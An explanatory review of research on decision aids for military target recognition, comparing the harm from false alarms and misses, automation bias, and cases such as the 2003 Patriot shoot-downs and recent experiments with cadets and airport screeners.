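When a second group of students could check the alarms, which took about eight seconds each time, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, they checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Checking reduced the amount of other work they did. In the conditions where at most half the alarms were true, students who could check completed about 61 orders for chemicals on average, compared with 75 for those who could not. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds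 changed little, but adding another task brought back part of the effect. Three of the 12 students in the condition with the fewest true alarms then ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

A soldier can usually look at the object the aid has marked, so these results suggest that many false alarms would lead to a lot of checking before soldiers began to ignore alerts. A busy soldier is more likely to start ignoring them.

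Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. When students had no way to check the system, they trusted its silence almost completely in the three conditions where silence was correct at least 86% of the time, although the share of false alarms varied widely. This is weak evidence against the view, because silence was most often correct in the conditions where alarms were least often true, which could have hidden a loss of reliance caused by false alarms. The researchers noted that they had not designed the experiments to detect such an effect.

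Evidence from working air traffic controllers also suggests that false alarms need not make people ignore alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered. They had often acted before the alert came, which means they were watching the traffic themselves. The researchers compared only five facilities, so they could have missed a modest effect, and they could not tell from the records how much attention the false alerts had taken from other work.

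The public may behave similarly. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. But residents' impressions of that share were unrelated to the real figure. Soldiers who check every alert themselves would have a far better idea of how often their aid is wrong.

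### What the students knew, and how poor their aids were

Dixon and colleagues told students with the imperfect aids which type of error to expect. This should have made it easier to treat alerts and silences separately, and to stop watching the gauge when the false-alarm-prone aid was silent. Its users still tracked poorly, which makes the loss of reliance more striking. But they may not have known that their aid never missed a failure. They had few silent trials to learn from, so a cautious student could reasonably have kept watching the gauge.

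The same information probably made the experiment understate the harm from misses. Students with the miss-prone aid knew from the start that they had to look for failures themselves. The screen also flashed red at the end of a trial if their answer was wrong, so they soon learned of any failure they had overlooked. A soldier may not find out that the aid has missed a target, or may find out only when the target opens fire.

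The aids' low reliability further limits the conclusion. Both were 60% reliable, below the roughly 70% at which Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid starts to help. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, and each alert raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%, so its users would have done better with it switched off. The experiment is good evidence that a nearly useless aid does more damage to the task it is meant to support when it sounds often than when it is mostly silent, but it is weaker evidence about an aid that is usually right.

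When the aid was better, the pilots studied by Wickens and Colcombe tracked better at a lower alert threshold, even though a lower threshold produces more false alarms. A general loss of reliance would have had the opposite effect. In the tank search, false marks still appeared to do more harm than misses when the aids were more reliable, but that result is hard to compare because the numbers of tanks were unequal.

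### Limits on lowering the threshold

If false alarms do more harm, engineers should set the threshold higher than they would if they considered only the aid's own errors. They would have to count both the targets the aid misses and the real targets that a soldier overlooks or reaches late because of false alarms.

Monfort and colleagues were particularly concerned about aids that let soldiers adjust the threshold themselves. A soldier may lower it because an unmarked enemy seems more dangerous than an extra mark to check. If false marks then cause the soldier to overlook real targets, the change defeats its purpose. The similar trust ratings in the tank search suggest that the soldier might not notice. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommended limiting how far users can lower the threshold, or training them in the risks, but also called for research on how people use such controls.

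A fixed limit is also risky because it would leave some targets unmarked that a lower setting would have shown. The main evidence that people can find those targets themselves comes from participants who had unlimited time to look.

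## The view that unchecked acceptance is the greater danger

Engineers have reason to set a threshold low because, if an aid must make errors, false alarms are better than misses. If the aid marks a rock, the soldier can check it in a few seconds and move on. If it fails to mark a tank, nothing draws the soldier's attention to that part of the scene, and the tank may go unnoticed until it fires, possibly killing people.

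In the earlier example, 100 of 5,000 scenes contain a target. Suppose a soldier checks every alert, recognises 95% of the real targets among them, and never searches a scene without an alert. Checking alerts can remove false alarms but cannot recover targets the aid missed, so the soldier finds about 90 targets with the loose threshold and about 54 with the strict one.

This argument depends on the soldier checking. Researchers who worry about automation bias, the tendency to depend too much on automation, doubt that people reliably do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the two forms this bias usually takes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a soldier overlooks a tank that the aid did not mark. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when a soldier reports a marked rock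 as a tank.

A low threshold creates few chances for errors of omission, where a soldier overlooks a target the aid missed, but many for errors of commission, where a soldier accepts a false alarm. The low-threshold aid in the example misses 5 targets but gives 980 false alarms. A soldier who accepted only 1% of those false alarms would report about ten targets that weren't there, twice the number of real ones the aid had missed. Worry about unchecked acceptance therefore supports a low threshold only if people check alerts much more carefully than they search scenes where the aid has given no alert.

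### Why rare misses may go unseen

The less often an aid misses a target, the less reason people have to search while it is silent, so the few targets it does miss are likely to go unnoticed. If a soldier with the strictly set aid searches all 4,894 silent scenes and finds nine in ten of the 43 missed targets, about four go unseen. A soldier with the loosely set aid who has stopped searching misses all five of the targets that the aid missed. In this example, the lower threshold saves a lot of searching but does not reduce the number of targets that nobody notices.

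Some evidence suggests that good aids make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low.

Searching less is sometimes justified, however. With the loosely set aid, the chance of a target in a scene where the aid gives no alert is below the 1 in 200 needed to justify a search, and ignoring those scenes misses at most five targets.

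The danger is greater if the aid gets worse without the soldier knowing. If the enemy adopted better camouflage and the aid began to miss 40 targets in 100 instead of 5, about one silence in 99 would hide a target, and searching would be worthwhile again. A soldier who no longer searches would have no way to find this out, whereas anyone checking the alerts would easily notice a rise in false alarms.

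### The search for camouflaged soldiers

In the early 2000s, the US Army sponsored a series of experiments on how people use an aid when looking for a camouflaged soldier. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues showed participants about 200 slides, each briefly, and asked whether a soldier was present. An aid also labelled every slide "present" or "absent". Nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma took part in the three experiments the group published in 2002.

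One way to look for over-dependence in such a task is to compare people's error rates on slides where the aid is wrong and slides where it is right. A higher error rate when the aid is wrong suggests that people have adopted some of its errors.

But anyone who makes sensible use of an imperfect aid will be wrong more often when the aid is wrong. Take a person with a d′ of 2 who has to judge slides of which half contain a soldier. Working alone, with an unbiased threshold, this person errs on 16% of them. Now add an aid that is right 75% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the person's own. The best strategy is to demand less evidence for agreeing with the aid than for contradicting it. If r is the share of the aid's verdicts that are right, the person should move their own threshold towards the aid's answer by

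ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′

which is ln 3 / 2, or about 0.55 standard deviations. The table compares this strategy with ignoring the aid and with copying it.

| | Errors when the aid is right | Errors when the aid is wrong | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the aid | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Person makes the best use of the aid | 6% | 33% | 13% |
| Person copies the aid | 0% | 100% | 25% |

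The person who makes the best use of the aid errs more than five times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. A large gap between the two error rates is therefore not enough to show that people rely on the aid too much.

The gap also combines wrong "absent" verdicts with wrong "present" ones, so it cannot show whether misses or false alarms mislead people more easily. An explicit "absent" verdict is also a more direct prompt than an aid simply marking nothing.

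A fairer test compares a person's overall accuracy when using an aid with the best that the person and aid could achieve together. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) used several such benchmarks to study how people work with an aid that is right 93% of the time. It noted that people using decision aids often fall short of the best possible performance. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, attributes the usual shortfall to disuse. Its main result is that operators use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

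These findings are a serious problem for the view that people generally accept too much, but less of a problem for the concern about omission. Participants in such experiments have to answer on every trial, so they return to the evidence each time, whereas a soldier on watch can stop searching without deciding to.

### Advice that comes after a decision

Dzindolet and colleagues also studied what happens when participants get the aid's verdict after making their own decision. Most chose to rely on themselves rather than the aid, even when the aid was better.

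One likely reason is that people who see the verdict first can use it to avoid the effort of a careful search, while those who see it afterwards have already searched and have an answer to defend.

But people do not always stay confident in their own judgement when a verdict comes late. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which one it had. After they answered, a humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

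When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72% of trials, and accuracy fell to 54% after a disagreement. In a further experiment with virtual robots, participants also reversed their answers in most cases.

The participants were very unsure of their answers. Those who gave way to the robot had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. They could not look at the marked image again, and nobody told them who had been right on earlier trials. Someone who assumes that a partner is as accurate as they are should consider both equally likely to be right when they disagree, so changing a doubtful answer is reasonable. But the participants were wrong to assume that the robot was accurate at all, because it had told them only that it could process images and was fallible.

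Order alone therefore doesn't determine whether people defer. A soldier may be able to resolve a disagreement with the aid by looking at the vehicle again, which Holbrook's participants could not do.

Delaying the verdict is also impractical for the aid's main job. The soldier in the earlier example would have to search all 5,000 scenes before seeing the aid's marks, so the aid would save no time. The method makes more sense for combat identification, where the soldier has already found an object and can form an opinion about it before seeing the aid's label.

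### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-documented field case comes from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them. It can fire when its crew authorises it, or automatically unless someone intervenes. It is more automated than most target recognition aids, but its crews also had to decide how far to trust its classifications.

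The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Tornado's friend-or-foe device did not reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

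The false classification came partly from what was in effect a loose threshold. The software's criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Training and missing equipment both contributed to the crew's acceptance of the label. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew also had little to check the label against, because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could not see the wider picture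 of air traffic without it.

The second shoot-down, of a US Navy F/A-18, is weaker evidence of a crew accepting a label. Hawley, who had worked on Patriot for decades as an Army engineering psychologist, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile to hit and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

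In Hawley's account, a person was present in the chain of command, as the fail-safe argument requires, but nobody looked at the evidence and decided to shoot. The system turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, and the officer either did not know or did not remember that it would. An Army board thought the officer should have stopped the engagement after launch, but Hawley considered that judgement unfair hindsight.

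In an earlier report for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) diagnosed automation bias among the operators but traced it to decisions other people had made years before. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information did not reach operator training. Hawley warned against blaming crews too much for doing what the Army had taught them to do.

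Kahn and colleagues attribute the fault to the organisation, rather than to a bias in the operator's judgement, when its procedures call for more trust in a machine than its accuracy warrants. Both the British inquiry and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report of the US investigation, state that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed the rules of engagement. Training soldiers to be less trusting would not have been enough while those rules and the one-minute deadline stayed the same.

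According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot was set up this way because a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system with operators who trust its software. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about 1 in 20,000 sorties but two of its eleven engagements. A false-alarm rate that would be tolerable when most tracks are hostile becomes very dangerous when nearly all are friendly.

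The two cases cannot show how often Patriot crews accepted false classifications, because the published accounts don't count the false tracks that crews recognised and left alone. Kahn and colleagues cite an example of the opposite failure, in which the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

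### Recent experiments with military personnel

Most experiments on automation bias have used civilians. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies in which experts did a task from their own field found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

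Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

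The cadets were less easily misled than the public. They switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials where the advice was right. The researchers' statistical model estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but whether the researchers described it as human or AI made little difference.

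Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' caution. Greater skill may also explain part of it, since the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. A difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in country, motivation and the year they took part.

The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice on 44.4% of trials and the public on 45.1%, far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easier trials on which they received AI advice. Since the advice was right about half the time, the 229 "rejections" appear to come from only about 258 trials with correct advice. Many of them must then be cases in which the cadet's first answer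 was already right, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets for strikes. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

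The comparison shows that participants trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers, but not whether they trusted either the right amount. People who approve too many strikes on an officer's recommendation could approve slightly fewer on the AI's and still accept recommendations they should question.

Both studies weaken the claim that military personnel will approve whatever an AI recommends. They provide much less evidence about errors of omission, which matter most to the case for a low threshold. The Israeli participants judged strikes that had already been proposed. The cadets always had an aircraft to classify, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not test errors of omission. Neither experiment required participants to decide whether to search ground where the aid had marked nothing.

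## The view that the worse error depends on the operator and the task

Some researchers doubt that either error is worse in general. People who struggle to multitask may need the aid's alerts and suffer most when it misses a target, while those who multitask easily can search without help, so false alarms may harm them more. The task could matter too. In the tank search, false marks did the most harm when the tanks were distant. Experiments that disagree about which error is worse may therefore have tested different people on different tasks.

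Chen and Terrence (2008) examined this possibility for the US Army Research Laboratory in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*. Unlike the West Point cadets, their participants had to keep deciding whether to search places where the aid had signalled nothing.

### A gunner who also operates a robot

The Army was planning a tank with a crew of three and a ground robot that nobody was assigned to operate. Based on a workload model, the gunner seemed able to operate it, but the simulated gunner sometimes stopped looking for targets while doing so. Chen and Terrence recreated the combined job in a simulator with 24 university students, 12 using each of two aids.

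Each student completed three 15-minute runs. The tank followed a route with ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians. The student turned the gunner's view with a joystick, engaged the soldiers and reported the civilians aloud. Meanwhile, the student looked for other targets through the robot's camera. Every 33 seconds, the student also answered a recorded question, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot. In one run, the student only watched the robot's video. In another, the robot drove itself, but the student also examined still images and filed reports. In the third, the student drove the robot. Students rated driving the most demanding and watching the least.

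The aid indicated only the target's direction, by vibrating one of eight pads on a belt and showing a dot on a diagram of the tank. In each run, the false-alarm-prone aid signalled all ten soldiers and gave eight false alarms. The miss-prone aid signalled two soldiers, missed the other eight and gave no false alarms. Both were 60% reliable, and the researchers told students that the aid was unreliable. Neither aid signalled civilians, so the share of civilians a student reported roughly measures how much the student was watching the scene.

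| Robot task | Aid | Soldiers found | Civilians found | Robot's targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | False-alarm-prone | 78% | 33% | 91% |
| | Miss-prone | 61% | 58% | 91% |
| Checking images | False-alarm-prone | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| | Miss-prone | 53% | 47% | 74% |
| Driving | False-alarm-prone | 64% | 32% | 77% |
| | Miss-prone | 50% | 41% | 64% |

Students found more soldiers with the false-alarm-prone aid in every run, but the overall difference between the aids was not statistically significant. The difference was also small given how much more help the false-alarm-prone aid gave. It pointed towards every soldier, yet its users found only about two-thirds of them. Users of the miss-prone aid found an average of 5.5 of the ten soldiers, so they must have found at least 3.5 of the eight that the aid missed.

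Users of the miss-prone aid also found more civilians, which suggests that they searched more, but this difference was not significant either. Even an aid that makes no errors can reduce searching. Chen, in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, describes an earlier experiment in which 20 students did similar work with and without a perfect aid. With the aid, the students found far more soldiers, but the share of civilians they found fell from 45% to 28%.

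The robot task offers some evidence that workload affects which error is worse. Users of the miss-prone and false-alarm-prone aids did equally well when they only had to watch the robot's video. When they had to drive the robot, users of the miss-prone aid found significantly fewer of its targets, presumably because they were also busy looking for soldiers. Chen and Terrence concluded that misses harm performance on a second task only when that task is demanding. But checking images was also fairly demanding, and users of the miss-prone aid did slightly better at it.

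### How attentional control changed the comparison

Before the runs, the students completed a 21-item survey of attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it at will. They rated how well statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another" described them. Chen and Terrence split the students into two groups at the median score. The table shows the share of soldiers that each group found.

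| Robot task | Good control, false-alarm-prone aid (7 people) | Good control, miss-prone aid (5) | Poor control, false-alarm-prone aid (5) | Poor control, miss-prone aid (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 74% | 62% | 82% | 60% |
| Checking images | 47% | 60% | 66% | 49% |
| Driving | 59% | 64% | 72% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 62% | 73% | 50% |

Students who reported poor control did much better with the false-alarm-prone aid. Chen and Terrence reported that students with good control did better with the miss-prone aid, but these students' simple averages were about the same with both aids, and Chen later described their performance as similar. The reversal was clearer in the robot task, where students with good control found more targets with the miss-prone aid and those with poor control found more with the false-alarm-prone aid.

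This pattern could arise if some people depend on the aid more than others. A gunner who mostly follows the aid might find 80% of the soldiers it signals but only 30% of the others. This gunner would find eight soldiers in ten with the false-alarm-prone aid and four in ten with the miss-prone aid. A second gunner who largely ignores the aid might find 60% of soldiers whether or not it signals them, and so would find six in ten with either aid.

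The second gunner can do better with the miss-prone aid only if the aid also affects how well the gunner searches. Checking false alarms might use up time, or a gunner who knows that the aid misses most soldiers might search more carefully. If checking eight false alarms reduced the second gunner's success rate from 60% to 50%, the gunner would find six soldiers with the miss-prone aid and five with the one prone to false alarms.

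Chen and Terrence interpreted their results in much this way. They thought students with poor control complied strongly with alerts, which helped them when the aid signalled every soldier, but also relied too much on the aid when it gave no alert. Students with good control acted on fewer alerts and searched more for themselves. The results for these students seemed to fit Meyer's account.

The number of soldiers found cannot confirm that the students with poor control trusted the aid too much. With the miss-prone aid, these students found 60% of soldiers while watching the video but only 40% while driving. Chen and Terrence took this drop as growing reliance under a heavier workload, but students who were too busy to search would produce the same figures. The students were still doing some searching, because complete reliance would have left them with only the two soldiers the aid signalled.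 Students with good and poor control also did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid.

The scoring also favoured people who followed alerts. Chen and Terrence counted the figures students found, but did not report shots at civilians or the time lost to false alarms. Turning towards a false alarm took a student only a few seconds. If following an alert had meant firing without checking the target, the same behaviour could have looked much worse.

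### How little 12 people per aid can show

The groups were too small to measure these effects precisely. In the driving run, students with poor control found 32 percentage points more of the soldiers with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone aid, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 58 points. Students with good control found 5 points more with the miss-prone aid, but the interval runs from 34 points in favour of the false-alarm-prone aid to 43 points in favour of the miss-prone aid.

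The groups also differed in spatial ability, such as skill at mentally rotating objects, which helped students find soldiers. Among students with good attentional control, five of the seven with the false-alarm-prone aid had high spatial ability, compared with one of the five with the miss-prone aid. The simple averages therefore hide an advantage for the miss-prone aid. Of these students, those with low spatial ability found 57% of soldiers with the miss-prone aid and 38% with the false-alarm-prone aid, while those with high spatial ability found 83% and 69%, respectively. But the 38% comes from two students and the 83% from one.

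The statistical support is uneven too. The interaction between attentional control and type of aid was significant for soldiers and for the robot's targets. Chen and Terrence also reported a significant interaction for civilians, but the test statistic they give corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Chen's book chapter describes the same 24 students, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

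A later experiment with 40 people from the Orlando area reproduced only half of the pattern. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, a conference paper by Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), reported it, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints the full account. Participants supervised four simulated ground robots, aided by a program that suggested new routes when, for example, a hostile area appeared on the map. The program was prone either to false alarms or to misses, and was either 60% or 90% reliable. Participants also searched the robots' video for armed insurgents, watched gauges and answered questions.

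With the 60% reliable, miss-prone program, people with poor attentional control made 60% of the necessary route changes and people with good control made 73%. With the 90% reliable version, both groups made 76%. These results support the idea that frequent misses are especially harmful to people who find it hard to divide their attention. But attentional control made no significant difference with the false-alarm-prone program. People with good control showed no sign of the reluctance to follow alerts that Chen and Terrence had inferred from the gunner experiment.

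The researchers attribute this to false alarms being easier to check. A real event put an icon on a map on the same screen, whereas the gunners had to look from one monitor to another. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

Participants also found significantly fewer insurgents with the miss-prone program, although the program did not help with that task under either setting. Misses therefore seem to have harmed a second task, as they did when the gunners had to drive. The comparison is not quite fair, because the miss-prone groups had ten real events in each run and the false-alarm-prone groups had five.

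Chen and Terrence suggested that their findings might help the Army select and train operators. They also recommended that future studies measure how well people switch attention, not only ask them about it. Until such studies exist, there is little basis for choosing a gunner's threshold from a survey score.

### Perceived risk and the decision to look again

The same person may also respond differently to the same errors when more seems to be at stake. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 72 students in Israel in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016). The students searched pictures for a blurred 3, as in Meyer's 2012 experiment. An aid indicated whether each picture contained a 3. The picture disappeared after one second, but a student could give up two points to see it for another three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost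 ten.

Half the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which showed red for "target" and green for "no target". The others were told they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which used two shades of blue. Both groups had the same pictures and points.

| Aid | "Target" verdicts that were right | "No target" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
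| Neutral | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm-prone | 60% | 80% |
| Miss-prone | 80% | 60% |

The description of the task made a clear difference only with the false-alarm-prone aid. Its users rechecked more than any other group when they thought they were screening for cancer, and less than any other group when they thought they were sorting tissue. In the cancer version, they often rechecked both kinds of verdict, although the aid's "no target" verdicts were right as often as the neutral aid's. Users of the miss-prone aid mainly rechecked "no target" verdicts under both descriptions.

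This looks like limited evidence that false alarms reduce reliance when the stakes seem high. Wiczorek and Meyer found no significant interaction between risk, type of aid and type of verdict, which would be needed to show the effect statistically. They had only about 12 students for each combination of aid and description, and they advised caution in interpreting the results.

Their other findings suggest that people are especially reluctant to miss something. Across all the aids, the cancer description increased rechecking of "no target" verdicts more than of "target" verdicts. Even users of the neutral aid rechecked "no target" more often, although both verdicts were equally accurate. Wiczorek and Meyer thought the fear of missing a target explained these results better than a special distrust caused by false alarms.

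Some of this rechecking was sensible. A right answer scored 20 points more than a wrong one, and a second look meant losing two points, so looking again was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. It could easily do that when one "no target" verdict in five was wrong. The scoring was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain why the description mattered.

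It is uncertain how far this applies to soldiers, for whom the danger is real and looking again may itself be dangerous. Evidence from other tasks is also limited. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, note that a 2017 experiment did not find that risk significantly changed how the two errors affect trust. With some Army funding, they planned to test the question on 80 people in a driving simulator. They predicted that errors would reduce trust more on straight, low-risk roads, because drivers would expect the automation to work well there.

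### Marks in the wrong place

An aid can also alert when a target is present but mark the wrong part of the scene. It might draw a box around a rock while a soldier lies in the trees nearby. Researchers call this a miscue. If evaluators record only whether the aid alerted on a scene with a target, they will count the miscue as a hit.

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied miscues with 112 professional airport security screeners and included 99 of them in the analysis. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated aid drew a red frame around possible explosives. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms.

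The three groups differed only in where the aid's wrong alarms appeared. For one group, they all appeared on bags with nothing prohibited inside, which made them ordinary false alarms. For another, they appeared on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The third group had an equal mix of the two. The aid missed the same share of bombs in every group, so the experiment did not test whether false alarms are worse than misses.

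Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when the aid gave miscues. In the group that had no ordinary false alarms, miscues appeared on only half of the knife images, so if they caused the whole loss in that group, the effect on those images would have been about 16 points. Detection of guns, which are easier to see, did not differ significantly between that group and the group with only ordinary false alarms. Screeners in every group detected at least 90% of bombs.

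The screeners agreed with far fewer wrong alarms than correct ones, so they were not simply accepting the marks. The group whose wrong alarms were all miscues agreed with the fewest wrong alarms. The screeners may have recognised that the frame did not contain a bomb but then stopped searching. Huegli and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not track the screeners' eyes. Response times and trust in the aid did not differ significantly between the groups, so a supervisor would not have noticed the problem from either measure.

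The group with both kinds of wrong alarm had half as many miscues but found no more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the mixture was harder to adapt to. When every wrong alarm was a miscue, a screener could learn that a frame without a bomb meant there was a gun or knife elsewhere. With real aids, a wrong frame would not be such a reliable hint. But if miscues caused losses only on the images where they appeared, fewer miscues should have meant fewer missed knives, so some of the difference may have come from chance differences between the groups.

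For airports, Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm for a second inspection and having screeners search the whole image for other items. A soldier will rarely have a colleague available for a second inspection. Lowering the threshold would also produce more misplaced marks in scenes that contain a target. The soldier can correctly dismiss such a mark and still miss the target if they stop searching.

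## Whether distrust or the display explains the harm from false alarms

In the airport experiment, screeners missed more knives when the aid framed the wrong part of a bag, but they trusted it about as much as screeners in the other groups did. False alarms may therefore do harm without reducing trust in the aid. The cause of the harm matters to designers because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more targets, while changing how alerts look and sound does not.

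### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is general distrust. False alarms lower people's overall opinion of the aid, so they doubt both its alerts and its silence. Psychologists call this a single-process account of trust, whereas Meyer's is a two-process account, in which people judge alerts and silences separately. If there is a single process, misses should also reduce reliance on both, so false alarms would do more harm only if they lowered trust further than misses did. If general distrust is the cause, engineers should raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, because changing how the display presents them would not make them correct.

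Another possibility is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A soldier who checks a box and finds a rock knows that the aid was wrong, but may never learn about the tank it failed to mark. If so, the difference in harm should disappear when people can see both kinds of error equally well. Designers could show soldiers the missed targets after an exercise, but that would only make them trust the aid less when it marks nothing, without making them act on alerts faster.

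Alerts could also do harm by interrupting people and cluttering their view. In the earlier example, at five seconds per alert, checking the loose threshold's 1,075 alerts would take about 90 minutes, and checking the strict threshold's 106 would take about 9. Monfort and colleagues add that conspicuous marks attract the eye automatically, so many false ones may spread attention too thinly. If this explanation is right, false alarms could do harm without reducing trust, and people should work normally when the aid gives no alerts. Less conspicuous marks and a higher threshold would both help.

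### Tests with equally visible errors

Researchers tested the role of visibility in a simulated baggage-screening task. The aid's verdict appeared as a text message at the start of every trial and feedback appeared as another at the end, so misses and false alarms looked alike. False alarms still led to poorer performance and less use of the aid than misses did. In a follow-up, the difference shrank when the researchers worded the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements.

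Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, tried to replicate the effect at Flinders University in Australia. They also tested whether people prefer an aid that shares their own leaning. They used a points system to encourage some participants to report targets readily, others to report them only when fairly sure, and others to be neutral. Target-present responses were faster with the miss-prone aid, whichever leaning the points encouraged. If a shared leaning mattered, participants who reported targets readily should have worked best with the false-alarm-prone aid.

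That result is weak evidence of general distrust, because Meyer's account also predicts faster responses to an aid whose alerts are more often right. Bartlett and McCarley found no general tendency for false alarms to harm overall response times or accuracy more than misses did.

The 2012 experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues also made false alarms and misses equally visible, by showing a cue before every picture and giving feedback after every answer. False alarms still eliminated students' reliance on the green cue, so the researchers rejected the simple version of the visibility explanation. They allowed that people might pay closer attention to alerts even when both errors are equally easy to see.

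Relying less on the cues did not make these students less accurate, however. Those whose red cues were right 75% of the time told targets from non-targets about as well as those whose green cues were right that often. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. If so, any doubt about the aid, whichever error caused it, would first make them stop relying on its silence. Wiczorek and Meyer's later rechecking experiment also supports this idea. That is a reason to try giving users better information before changing the threshold.

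### When the error is obvious

How obvious an error is may matter more than whether it is a miss or a false alarm. In a target-detection task, Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found that people who had seen an aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where its advice would have been most useful. They also performed worse overall. Easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects. A soldier who sees the aid mark an obvious barn as a tank might therefore reject a correct mark on a distant vehicle.

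This is a form of general distrust that either false alarms or misses can cause. Designers could reduce it by telling users which scenes are difficult for the aid, so that an obvious mistake on one kind of object does not make them distrust its advice on others.

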